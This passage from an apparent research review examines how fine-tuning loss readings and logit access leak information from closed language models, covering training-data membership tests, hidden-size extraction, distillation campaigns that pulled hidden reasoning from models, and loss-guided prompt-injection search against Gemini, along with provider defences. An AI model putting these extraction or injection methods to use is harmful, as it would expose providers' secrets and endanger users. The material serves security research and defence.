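| The same, but with the data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The model before its final phase of training | 0.603 | 87 |

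Using more texts does not help if the comparison texts are of a different kind. Scientific papers made up about 90% of the inserted tokens, and the training also lowered the loss on unseen papers by 0.0421 nats per token, almost twice the effect of including a paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test falsely indicated training on the papers more than 99.9% of the time.

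Dataset inference, which tests whether a whole dataset was used in training, faces the same difficulty. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods on 25 models, including models tuned on medical questions and Polish text. Only 201 of the 335 results were correct.

The first method computes several loss-based scores for the suspect texts and for a set of known non-members. It uses half of the texts to learn how to combine the scores, and the other half to test whether the suspect texts look more like training data. With 2,000 texts per set and non-members from the same source, it gave the correct answer in 28 of 32 cases. It was much less reliable for benchmarks, where the natural comparison is between the published training questions and the test questions. These can differ in style or difficulty, and such differences sometimes caused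 false positives.

The second method, from *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), generates artificial non-members when no real ones are available. It was right in only 12 of the same 32 cases, probably because 2,000 texts were too few to train a good generator. The third method, CoDeC, puts another example from the dataset in front of each text. This normally lowers the loss on unfamiliar text, but lowers it less, or even raises it, if the model was trained on the dataset. CoDeC gave a positive result in all 32 cases, so it was right in exactly half. It could detect that the model was familiar with a kind of text, but not which part of a dataset the model had been trained on.

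### What a loss reading adds for a closed model

Labunets and colleagues obtained losses for texts of their choice from Gemini's fine-tuning service. With that kind of access, a customer can get the loss on any article, book passage or benchmark question. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) later excluded closed models as impossible to test, on the grounds that services such as OpenAI's do not give customers the loss on their inputs.

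The readings should also be precise enough for this test. A difference of 22 nats over 1,000 tokens would be easy to see in Gemini's summed losses if every text had the same prompt and therefore the same offset. GPT-4.1's mean loss includes extra tokens, which can distort the comparison. If a passage breaks off mid-sentence, an end-of-reply token with a probability of 0.001 would raise the mean over 1,002 tokens by 0.007, about a third of the effect the tester is looking for.

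A more serious obstacle is the lack of a good reference model. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4.1 with a given article left out. An open model or an older OpenAI model could serve as the reference, but it would differ from GPT-4.1 far more than the earlier version of OLMo 2 differed from the final one. Even with that earlier version as the reference, the AUC was only 0.603.

Known non-members are also hard to find, because the companies do not publish their training data. Texts written after the training cutoff are safe choices, but they bring back the problem with dates. An organisation that plans ahead could copy the coin-flip design by writing pairs of similar texts, publishing one of each pair at random and keeping the other private. If the published texts later had lower losses, date or style could not explain the difference. The method would still need enough pairs to make up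 for the poor reference model, and would not help with texts already published.

### Whether the evidence survives later training

A loss reading usually comes from an instruction-tuned model, not the raw pretrained weights, which weakens the evidence but need not eliminate it. When Banaei and colleagues put both OLMo 2 models through the full official post-training, inserted documents kept 89% of their average advantage, while the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. However, they scored the documents as plain text, whereas a fine-tuning service would place them in a conversation.

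Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can hide more evidence of contamination. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), it reduced the AUC of a loss-based contamination test from 0.85 to 0.63, but it had little effect in the OLMo 2 experiment. If a model has had heavy later training, a high loss on a text is therefore poor evidence that its developer did not train on that text.

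*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied a harder case, in which the tester can query only a model tuned for a different task. The researchers trained and tuned imitation models on known data, then taught a classifier to recognise how pretraining on an example affects a tuned model's outputs. This worked mainly on image classifiers, and they also tried it on two tuned versions of a public language model. The tester must know the model's architecture, training procedure and kinds of data, which a customer of Gemini or GPT-4.1 does not know.

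### Tests that really retrain the model

The closest published case to a membership test based on loss values used ordinary fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, which changes the model's weights. In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on part of a suspect dataset and compared its completions of the remaining texts before and after. They assumed that retraining on familiar data changes the completions more than training on new data does, so they compared the change with the one they measured for a set of texts known not to be in the training data.

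The change for books thought to be in GPT-3.5's training data differed from the change for non-members (p = 0.00006), while there was no evidence of a difference for other books (p = 0.711). The test cost about $156. But the books came from BookMIA, and *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes its non-members as newer books. The date or fame of the books could therefore explain some of the result. Xiong and colleagues also had good results on open models when members and non-members came from the same sources, which makes the method itself more credible.

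A customer could combine loss readings with real training. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) scores each text, trains the model on known non-members of the same kind, and scores the text again. The scores of other unseen texts improve noticeably, while those of members hardly change. The original model is therefore the reference for the tuned one. A customer who can fine-tune an already tuned model could take both readings through the service. The method still needs non-members that do not differ in date from the members.

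Tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its earlier training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes how Javier Rando tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and got it to output pieces of New York Times articles. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper rejects that figure because it counts five-word matches and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, as genuine.

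Fine-tuning can make memorised text easier or harder to extract. In *Memorization* (2025), tuning on 500 or more samples recovered text from several books that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had stopped reproducing. But *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that tuning made it harder to extract code from the pretraining data.

A loss reading could check for this kind of memorisation without changing the model. The customer would put the opening of a passage in the prompt and use the next 50 tokens as the target text. At an ordinary 2 nats per token, the total loss would be 100 nats. If the total were only 2 nats, the model would reproduce all 50 tokens about 14% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had memorised them. This test would need no reference model. However, it would miss the many texts that a model has trained on but not memorised,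 and a widely quoted passage might have reached the training data from somewhere other than the publisher's own copy.

Other parts of an AI system can reveal membership more directly. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) examines components that filter training data, prepare inputs, screen outputs or block suspicious queries. Some systems, for example, have a filter that stops the model from repeating its training data word for word. If a user gets the model to produce a text and the filter blocks it, the user learns that the text was in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues report that this can make membership inference nearly perfect, and they used it to work out the training cutoff of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Unlike a loss, the filter reveals membership even if training on the text hardly changed the model, because it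 compares the output with the training data itself.

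## Estimating a model's hidden size from its token probabilities

A large enough collection of token probabilities also reveals a model's hidden size. To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and computes every token's probability from it. The hidden size is the length of this vector. It roughly indicates how large the model is, and companies usually keep it secret for closed models. In 2024, two teams measured the hidden size of OpenAI models through the ordinary interface. Loss readings could in principle supply the same data, but no published work appears to have used a fine-tuning service for this.

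### Why the probabilities depend on the hidden size

The model multiplies its final hidden vector by a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The model then raises *e* to each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose a model has a hidden size of 2 and a vocabulary of four words, whose rows in the matrix are (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "blue", (1, 1) for "green" and (2, −1) for "black". If the hidden vector is (2, 1), the score for "black" is 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3. Three prompts might give these scores:

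| Prompt | Hidden vector | Red | Blue | Green | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

Each score in the third row is twice the score in the second row minus the score in the first. For "black", that is 2 × (−1) − 3 = −5. The hidden vectors have the same relationship, and because each contains only two numbers, the row for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two rows. A table's rank is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, however many prompts are added. In general, the rank of a table of scores cannot exceed the hidden size.

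An outsider who sees only the scores can therefore add prompts until the rank stops rising. The table must have more rows and more columns than the hidden size, since its rank can't exceed either number. This is easy because vocabularies are much larger than hidden sizes; GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, has about 100,000 tokens.

Interfaces return log-probabilities instead of scores. A token's log-probability is its score minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores. That logarithm is the same for every token after a given prompt (3.92, 4.35 and 5.70 for the three prompts above). Subtracting one number from all the entries in each row can raise the rank by at most one, so the limit on the rank becomes the hidden size plus one, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows. Subtracting the same token's log-probability from the others in each row restores the original limit.

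Because of rounding, real rows are never exact combinations of each other. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which splits the table into independent patterns and gives the strength of each, called its singular value. They take the rank to be the number of singular values before a sharp drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on six open models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024) and came within one of the true hidden size for five. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the weakest patterns were too weak to detect without 64-bit arithmetic. The method counts only dimensions with a detectable effect, which are occasionally fewer than the model has.

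### The 2024 measurements

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most probable tokens, but it let customers add a "logit bias" of up to 100 to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the original top token. If a token with a bias of 100 had a log-probability 92 nats above the original top token's, its unbiased score was 8 below. By repeating this with other tokens, they could find the score of any token relative to the original top token.

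| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the final layer, the matrix that turns hidden vectors into scores, for less than $20 in total. They recovered it only up to an unknown linear transformation, because changing the matrix and the hidden vectors together can leave the scores unchanged.

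Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently developed nearly the same method. They collected almost 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They still estimated the hidden size at 4,096, reasoning that hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two and that about 500 corrupted outputs would account for the higher apparent rank.

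The estimate of 4,096 is therefore partly a guess. Hidden sizes are often not powers of two. The hidden size of babbage-002 is 1,536, for example, and the measured range here includes 4,608, which is nine times 512. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models with a hidden size of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, but that a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, could have many more.

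"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" argues that the benefits of this leak outweigh the harm, because customers can use it to audit providers. For example, if a model's log-probabilities change but still fit the old low-rank pattern, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

### How providers restricted log-probabilities

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected providers in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days and OpenAI did so on March 3, 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. A customer reported the effect in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. The bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities.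 Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

Log-probabilities themselves also became harder to get. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still gave access to them, and only for a handful of models. (This overlooks Google, which offered them for Gemini on Vertex AI.)

The restrictions increased the number of queries the attack needs but did not prevent it. OpenAI still lets customers bias tokens on some models, and a customer can find a token's score by adjusting its bias until the model just begins to output it. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the best method of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, extracted a small model's final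 layer using only its output tokens, again up to a linear transformation.

A newer approach needs no logit bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports recovering a model's hidden size, depth and parameter count from single log-probabilities. The loss on a one-token answer also gives a single log-probability, so the approach might work through a fine-tuning service too.

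### What the table can and cannot reveal

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) uses small artificial models, whose inner workings are fully known, to test when the existing attack fails. It does not propose a new attack.

Khilar added random noise to the scores of a model with a hidden size of 64. The singular values still dropped right after the 64th even when the noise was about as large as the scores, although the 64th was then only 2.6 times the 65th. The error in the recovered final layer grew in proportion to the noise. Someone with imprecise data could therefore still find the hidden size even if they couldn't copy the layer accurately. Noise would probably hide the size more easily in real models, since some of their patterns can be very faint, as in GPT-2 Small.

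A second artificial model also had a hidden size of 64, but its inputs varied in only eight independent ways before passing through a nonlinear layer. That layer spread the eight dimensions over a curved surface, and the rank was 40, which matched neither the hidden size nor the input dimension. Khilar measured the dimension of the surface itself as 7 to 8.

More output data would not reveal the rest of that model. One matrix below the final layer had 2,048 weights, which could change along 1,792 dimensions without affecting any output, so outputs alone could not determine them.

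### Filling the table with loss readings

Fine-tuning losses give customers the log-probability of any token they choose, which the restrictions on logit bias had stopped them from getting. A customer could pair each of several thousand prompts with each of several thousand one-token answers and arrange the losses in a table, with a row for each prompt and a column for each answer. Labunets and colleagues mention hidden-size extraction as related research but did not attempt it with Gemini, so whether it would work has to be inferred from what they found out about the service.

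With Gemini's prompt-dependent offset K(X), the loss for a one-token answer Y is

reported loss = K(X) + log of the total for X − score of Y after X

The first two terms are the same for every answer in a row, so together they add a single number to the whole row and raise the rank by at most one. Log-probabilities already contain such a term, so K(X) does not raise the limit above the hidden size plus one.

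A hidden token after the answer is a more serious problem. The model computes that token's probability from a new hidden vector that depends on both the prompt and the answer, so the token's contribution to the loss does not have to follow the low-rank pattern. GPT-4.1's reported loss probably includes such a token. If the token's probability varied between 0.99 and 1, the total loss would change by up to 0.01 nats, a thousand times one unit in the last digit of Gemini's losses. To avoid this, the customer would need prompts that make the model almost always stop after one token, whichever token that is.

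Longer answers cause the same problem, because the loss on the second token depends on both the prompt and the first token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty built tables of the scores that open models give to tokens following longer continuations. These tables are close to low-rank, but the singular values of the OLMo 7B table fall gradually, following a power law, so there is no sharp drop from which to read the hidden size.

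To keep answers to one token, the customer must know how the model divides text into tokens. For Gemini, Labunets and colleagues used the tokenizer it shares with Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. OpenAI publishes a tokenizer library.

The shuffling of Gemini's losses would not have affected this estimate. Jobs of the same size shared one shuffled order, so if a customer had submitted the same answers in the same order for every prompt, every row of the table would have been shuffled the same way. That only rearranges the table's columns, which does not change its rank.

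### How many readings it would take

For a hidden size of 4,096, the table needs more than 4,096 rows and more than 4,096 columns, which means at least 16.8 million readings. Leaving parts of the table empty would not reduce this minimum, because even a table of the lowest possible rank contains more than 4,096² independent numbers.

That is about 16,800 jobs of 1,000 examples each. Labunets and colleagues saw jobs take 10 minutes on Gemini 1.0 Pro and up to 40 minutes on 1.5 Flash. If the customer submitted the jobs one after another, they would take about 117 days on 1.0 Pro and up to 466 days on 1.5 Flash. The drop would also be hard to see in a table of the minimum size. Finlayson and colleagues suggest collecting about 1,000 more outputs than the hidden size. A table of 5,000 prompts and 5,000 answers would need 25 million readings, which would take 174 days on 1.0 Pro.

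These figures are high but not prohibitive. Carlini and colleagues put the number of queries for each GPT-3.5 model under 40 million, which is the same order of magnitude, and Google did not charge for tuning at the time. Running ten jobs at once would have cut 174 days to about 17, although Labunets and colleagues found that parallel jobs from one account slowed each other down. They did not hit a rate limit, and they point out that an attacker could use several accounts.

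The final layer would have been much harder to get, because the table would need a column for every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4,096 prompts, that is 410 million readings, which would take nearly eight years of consecutive jobs on 1.0 Pro.

### Rounding and noise

Much of the imprecision in a model's arithmetic doesn't affect the estimate of its hidden size. Errors before the final multiplication change the hidden vector, but any hidden vector gives a row that fits the low-rank pattern. This probably explains why Carlini and colleagues saw no meaningful difference when they rounded the weights of Llama 7B to 8 or even 4 bits.

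However, all the scores in a row must come from the same hidden vector. In a table of losses, each score comes from a separate run of the model, and tiny differences between runs could obscure the pattern. Gemini's service seems to have been consistent, since identical examples in the same job had identical losses. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's ordinary interface returned one of several slightly different outputs at random. Every reply included two tokens they had not biased, and they used the gap between those tokens' scores to identify the version. A loss reading is a single number, so it can't be checked this way.

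Rounding in the reported losses could also hide the drop that follows the real singular values. With Gemini's five decimal places, rounding errors in a 5,000 by 5,000 table would create false singular values of up to about 0.0004. If the scores behaved like random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the smallest of the 4,096 real singular values would be at least 0.7, so the drop would be obvious. In a real model, the smallest could be far lower. The sample loss in OpenAI's guide has only three decimal places, and the customer would have to multiply GPT-4.1's mean loss by three to get the total, which would triple the rounding error. If all its losses are rounded that coarsely, the false singular values could reach 0.12, and the drop might disappear.

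Babbage-002 would have been the best model for testing this, because OpenAI has confirmed that its hidden size is 1,536 and once let customers fine-tune it. A minimal table would have required about 2.4 million readings, which would have taken 16 days at the speed of Gemini 1.0 Pro.

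## How providers limited what the loss reveals

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the leak in Gemini's tuning losses on November 18, 2024. In early April 2025, Google stopped customers of the Gemini API from setting a learning rate below 0.001 or a batch size below 4. Google told the researchers that the higher learning rate would "rule out small perturbations", and that with larger batches attackers "can no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs".

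Each limit blocked measurements that the other allowed. If providers had set only a minimum learning rate, each job would still have revealed the original model's loss on one text, because the first loss is always measured before training changes the model. A minimum batch size would have hidden the losses of single texts, but without a minimum learning rate, every average in a long job would still have described the original model. With both limits, a job gave one average loss for the original model, and the later averages came from a model that training had already changed.

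The learning-rate limit was strict because it prevented customers from choosing learning rates lower than 0.001, which had been one of Google's own defaults. But the Gemini API's last tunable model became unavailable in May 2025, so the limits applied for only a month or two, which was too short to learn much about how they hindered developers.

### Four services compared

Labunets and colleagues compared the settings of four services in April 2025. One of them, the cloud service Amazon Bedrock, let customers tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The last column updates the comparison.

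| Service | Minimum learning-rate setting | Minimum batch size | Order of examples | Since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | 0.001 (earlier 10⁻⁴⁵) | 4 (earlier 1) | Fixed | No tunable models since May 2025 |
| Vertex AI | 10⁻⁴⁵ (not rechecked in April) | Chosen by the service | Fixed | Open |
| OpenAI | 10⁻⁵ (earlier 10⁻³¹) | 1 | Customer can control it | No new jobs after January 6, 2027 |
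| Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock | 0.1 | Chosen by the service | Fixed | Claude tuning still on offer in May 2026 |

The learning-rate settings can't be compared directly because OpenAI's is a multiplier. Amazon's 0.1 is presumably a multiplier too, since an actual learning rate of 0.1 would ruin most language models.

According to Labunets and colleagues, their attack works if a service accepts learning rates between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁵, allows a batch size of 1, and shuffles the examples in an order that is either fixed or under the customer's control. The Gemini API and OpenAI both met these conditions before 2025, but neither did by April 2025. Bedrock's minimum learning rate was far too high for the attack. The researchers could not tell whether Google had extended its fix to Vertex AI, because authorisation errors prevented them from rechecking it.

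OpenAI's minimum appeared around January 2025, while the team was trying the attack on GPT-4 models with multipliers of 10⁻³¹ and below. The team had not reported anything to OpenAI and did not know why it made the change. OpenAI might have noticed their unusual jobs or decided to reject values that looked like mistakes. Its limit is much looser than Google's and still allows updates 100,000 times smaller than the default.

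The companies' documentation does not reliably state such limits. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* describes the multiplier as a number or "auto" and mentions no minimum, and another OpenAI reference page allows any value above zero. A customer would discover the real limit only when the service rejected a job. Google Cloud now also takes a multiplier, with a default of 1 and no stated minimum. Its tuning requests have no batch size setting, so customers cannot ask for batches of one, but the console still shows tuning metrics.

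### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026. According to its timetable, from July 2 it also turned away organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models stop working when their base models do, so a GPT-4.1 model tuned on that last day will be usable only until January 14.

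OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need to tune a model. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for steering AI agents without retraining them and so has an interest in this explanation. In an OpenAI forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer suspected a shortage of computing power instead.

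The quoted passages don't mention security or loss values, and there is no evidence that the leak influenced the decision. The closure will still stop people from reading losses through OpenAI's own service. The July rule had already excluded anyone who ran jobs only to read the losses, because they have no reason to use the resulting models.

OpenAI's models will remain tunable through Microsoft for a while. Microsoft plans to offer training for GPT-4.1 until it retires the base model, and to keep the tuned versions running for another year. It promised training for GPT-4o only until the end of September 2026. Google Cloud's tuning instructions use Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example. Sawers reported in May 2026 that customers could still tune Claude through Bedrock, but didn't say which version.

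The models available for fine-tuning are mostly older or smaller ones. In the forum thread, a developer listed only GPT-4.1 variants for supervised tuning at OpenAI, plus o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI has confirmed that it will add no new models before the service closes, so users cannot get loss values for its most capable models through that service.

Services for open-weight models have no comparable secret to protect. Tinker, a training service from the company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers tune models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can compute the loss of a text under such a model on rented hardware, one text at a time and without any training. Hiding the loss would only inconvenience customers, so the service can safely report a log-probability for every token. The model's developer may want to keep the training data secret, but releasing the weights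 already gave outsiders every loss they could use to investigate it. The service still has to keep its customers' training files and tuned models confidential.

### What the companies want to keep secret

Much of the companies' recent concern is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, but they worry about rivals distilling those models without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that malicious actors could reproduce a model's core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

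OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain the reasoning that its models produce before they answer, which OpenAI hides from users. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI first saw low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. They had found a way to make the models write out the hidden reasoning in plain text, and OpenAI has since blocked this method. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, but Johnson notes that it published no evidence for this.

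Other accounts describe larger operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that in September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. The agencies also stressed that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

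Hidden reasoning is particularly valuable for this purpose. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, smaller models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries of it (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

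Loss readings would be of little help to a distiller, who wants large amounts of text written by the closed model, because each reading is a single number about a text the outsider already has. The closest use would be grading answers. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, Claude scored answers against a set of criteria, and another model could then learn from the scores. A loss also scores an answer, but only by how probable it is under the closed model, and getting that score requires a tuning job that takes minutes, while an ordinary request takes seconds.

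The loss gives more direct evidence about other secrets, and companies have different reasons for keeping each one. Google limited what the loss reveals because it helped attackers find prompt injections, which can harm the people who use Gemini. Evidence about training data could expose a company to copyright claims. A model's hidden size could help competitors estimate what it costs to run, and OpenAI asked researchers not to publish the hidden sizes of two GPT-3.5 models. Secrecy about which model is being served is harder to justify as protecting customers, because they may want the losses to check that they are getting the model they paid for.

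### What each defence would hide

A minimum learning rate blurs the loss readings only if it is high enough to change the model noticeably between them. In the earlier made-up example, a step at Gemini's default of 0.001 lowered the loss on a text by about 0.1 nats, so a step at a thousandth of the default would lower it by only about 0.0001 nats. A minimum that low would hide almost nothing, although it would hardly affect honest developers, because few of them train so slowly. To blur the readings, the provider has to raise the minimum into the range that is useful for training, where developers have good reasons to choose their own value.

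Larger batches hide the loss of a single text in an average. They give less protection to secrets that outsiders infer from many texts, because average losses still differ between models, and between collections a model was trained on and collections it wasn't. Larger batches mainly burden developers with little data. Microsoft's automatic batch size is one for 500 examples and reaches four only at 2,000. With 500 examples, a minimum of four would reduce the number of updates per epoch from 500 to 125. The developer could compensate with more epochs or a higher learning rate, but would have to find settings that work.

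Fresh shuffling means putting the examples in a new random order for every job, instead of reusing one order as Gemini's service did. Labunets and colleagues accept that this would break the link between losses and texts, but they don't think it would stop an attacker, who could still take one reading per job. It would make the attack much slower, though. Their search used about 90,000 readings for each injection, which would take 62 days at one minute per job, compared with 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro.

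With fresh shuffling, developers can no longer change one setting and keep the rest of a job identical to see what that setting does. A provider could mostly avoid this problem by deriving the order from the training file's contents and a secret key. The same file would always have the same order, but an order recovered from one file would not apply to another.

None of the four services is known to round its losses for secrecy. Rounding would be easy, but its effect depends heavily on what the outsider wants to know. If OpenAI rounded GPT-4.1's mean loss to two decimals, the error would be at most 0.005 nats. For a one-token answer, the mean covers three tokens, so the error in the total loss would be at most 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 nats. A reported loss of 0.40 would then mean a joint probability between 0.297 and 0.306 for the three tokens. That error of about 1.5% would not hinder someone looking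 for a prompt injection.

Tests for training data would also still work with this rounding. In the coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2, the difference in loss between an inserted document and its partner had a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats per token. Rounding each loss to two decimals would raise that to about 0.0312 and increase the number of pairs needed by less than 2%.

Rounding to two decimals would interfere much more with an estimate of hidden size. In a table of 5,000 prompts and 5,000 one-token answers, it would create false singular values of up to about 1.2. The smallest real ones in the earlier idealised example were around 0.7, so the sharp drop that reveals the hidden size would vanish. Such rounding could protect a model's dimensions while leaving the other information almost as exposed. Developers would miss only very small changes late in training, such as a fall from 0.134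 to 0.131.

Random noise can be larger than a rounding error, but it also makes the loss less informative to developers. If a provider added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats per token to the loss of each text, the coin-flip test would need nearly three times as many pairs. That is somewhat under 40 instead of 13, still a small number for a publisher with thousands of articles. The noise would also be more than a fifth of the validation loss of 0.134 in OpenAI's sample result. Developers could average out the noise over many steps, but anyone testing a whole collection could average it out too.

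Gemini's losses improved the search for prompt injections despite the unexplained offset and the errors in matching losses to texts. This suggests that a provider would have to add a lot of noise to make the losses useless to an attacker.

Withholding the loss altogether would be the most effective defence, but it would also be the hardest on developers, who would have to test finished models and guess which setting had gone wrong. As a compromise, a provider could report one average per epoch over the whole training file. In a file of 1,000 examples, a difference of 22 nats in one text would move that average by 0.022 nats. But a developer who trains for three epochs would get only three points on the loss curve, and might not notice until the end of an epoch that training had failed near the start.

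Some secrecy about the loss comes from poor documentation. Labunets and colleagues note that an attack can be weaker when providers do not explain how they compute the loss, but the researchers' own search worked without a full explanation. Poor documentation can also lead honest customers to misread their own results, as with GPT-4.1's two extra tokens.

Providers also screen training files for harmful content before a job starts, to stop customers from training a model to misbehave. The screening can catch well-known phrases from prompt injections, but Labunets and colleagues consider it an incomplete defence because attackers can disguise their data. Someone reading losses would usually have nothing to disguise, because a newspaper paragraph, a benchmark question and a list of colour names are all ordinary training data. Stricter screening could also block honest work, such as training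 a model to recognise prompt injections, because the training data must include examples of them.

### Whether the limits are worth their cost

Labunets and colleagues doubt that restricting the settings is a good general solution. They argue that developers need control over the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and order of examples because the best values depend on the data. Datasets of different sizes need different learning rates, and low rates often make training more stable. They add that hosting fine-tuning is expensive for the provider, perhaps more so than serving the models, so a service that becomes less useful may no longer be worth running.

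Google imposed the limits anyway, and it had a reasonable case. They inconvenienced developers who wanted low learning rates or very small batches, but better prompt injections put Gemini's users at risk, and those users had no say in how the tuning service worked.

The argument about usefulness is strong for learning rates near the default but weak for extreme ones, because nobody tunes a model at 10⁻⁴⁰ to improve it. This also makes it hard to accept the researchers' statement that their jobs were indistinguishable from benign ones. The training files may have looked ordinary, but a provider could have noticed 90 jobs at a learning rate that could not change the model. Checking for such patterns would have inconvenienced honest developers very little, although it would have become less effective once attackers moved to more plausible settings.

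Providers can also protect users from prompt injections without hiding the loss, by training models to resist them, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. This leaves developers' settings unchanged but doesn't help keep training data or model size secret.

OpenAI's reason for closing its fine-tuning service weakens the commercial side of the researchers' argument. If most customers can get what they want from a prompt, fewer of them will mind being unable to use a particular learning rate. But some customers do depend on tuning. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one wrote that the closure might save money but "kind of hurts the main appeal" of OpenAI's services. Another developer worried about having wasted money on tuned models that would stop working along with their base model.

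The same disagreement has arisen over hidden reasoning. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because they are often the earliest sign that an AI agent is going wrong and may let a customer stop it before it does damage. This use is more urgent than choosing a learning rate, but the reasoning is also more valuable to competitors than a loss value. In both cases the provider decides how much customers may see, though it bears only part of the harm when they see too little.
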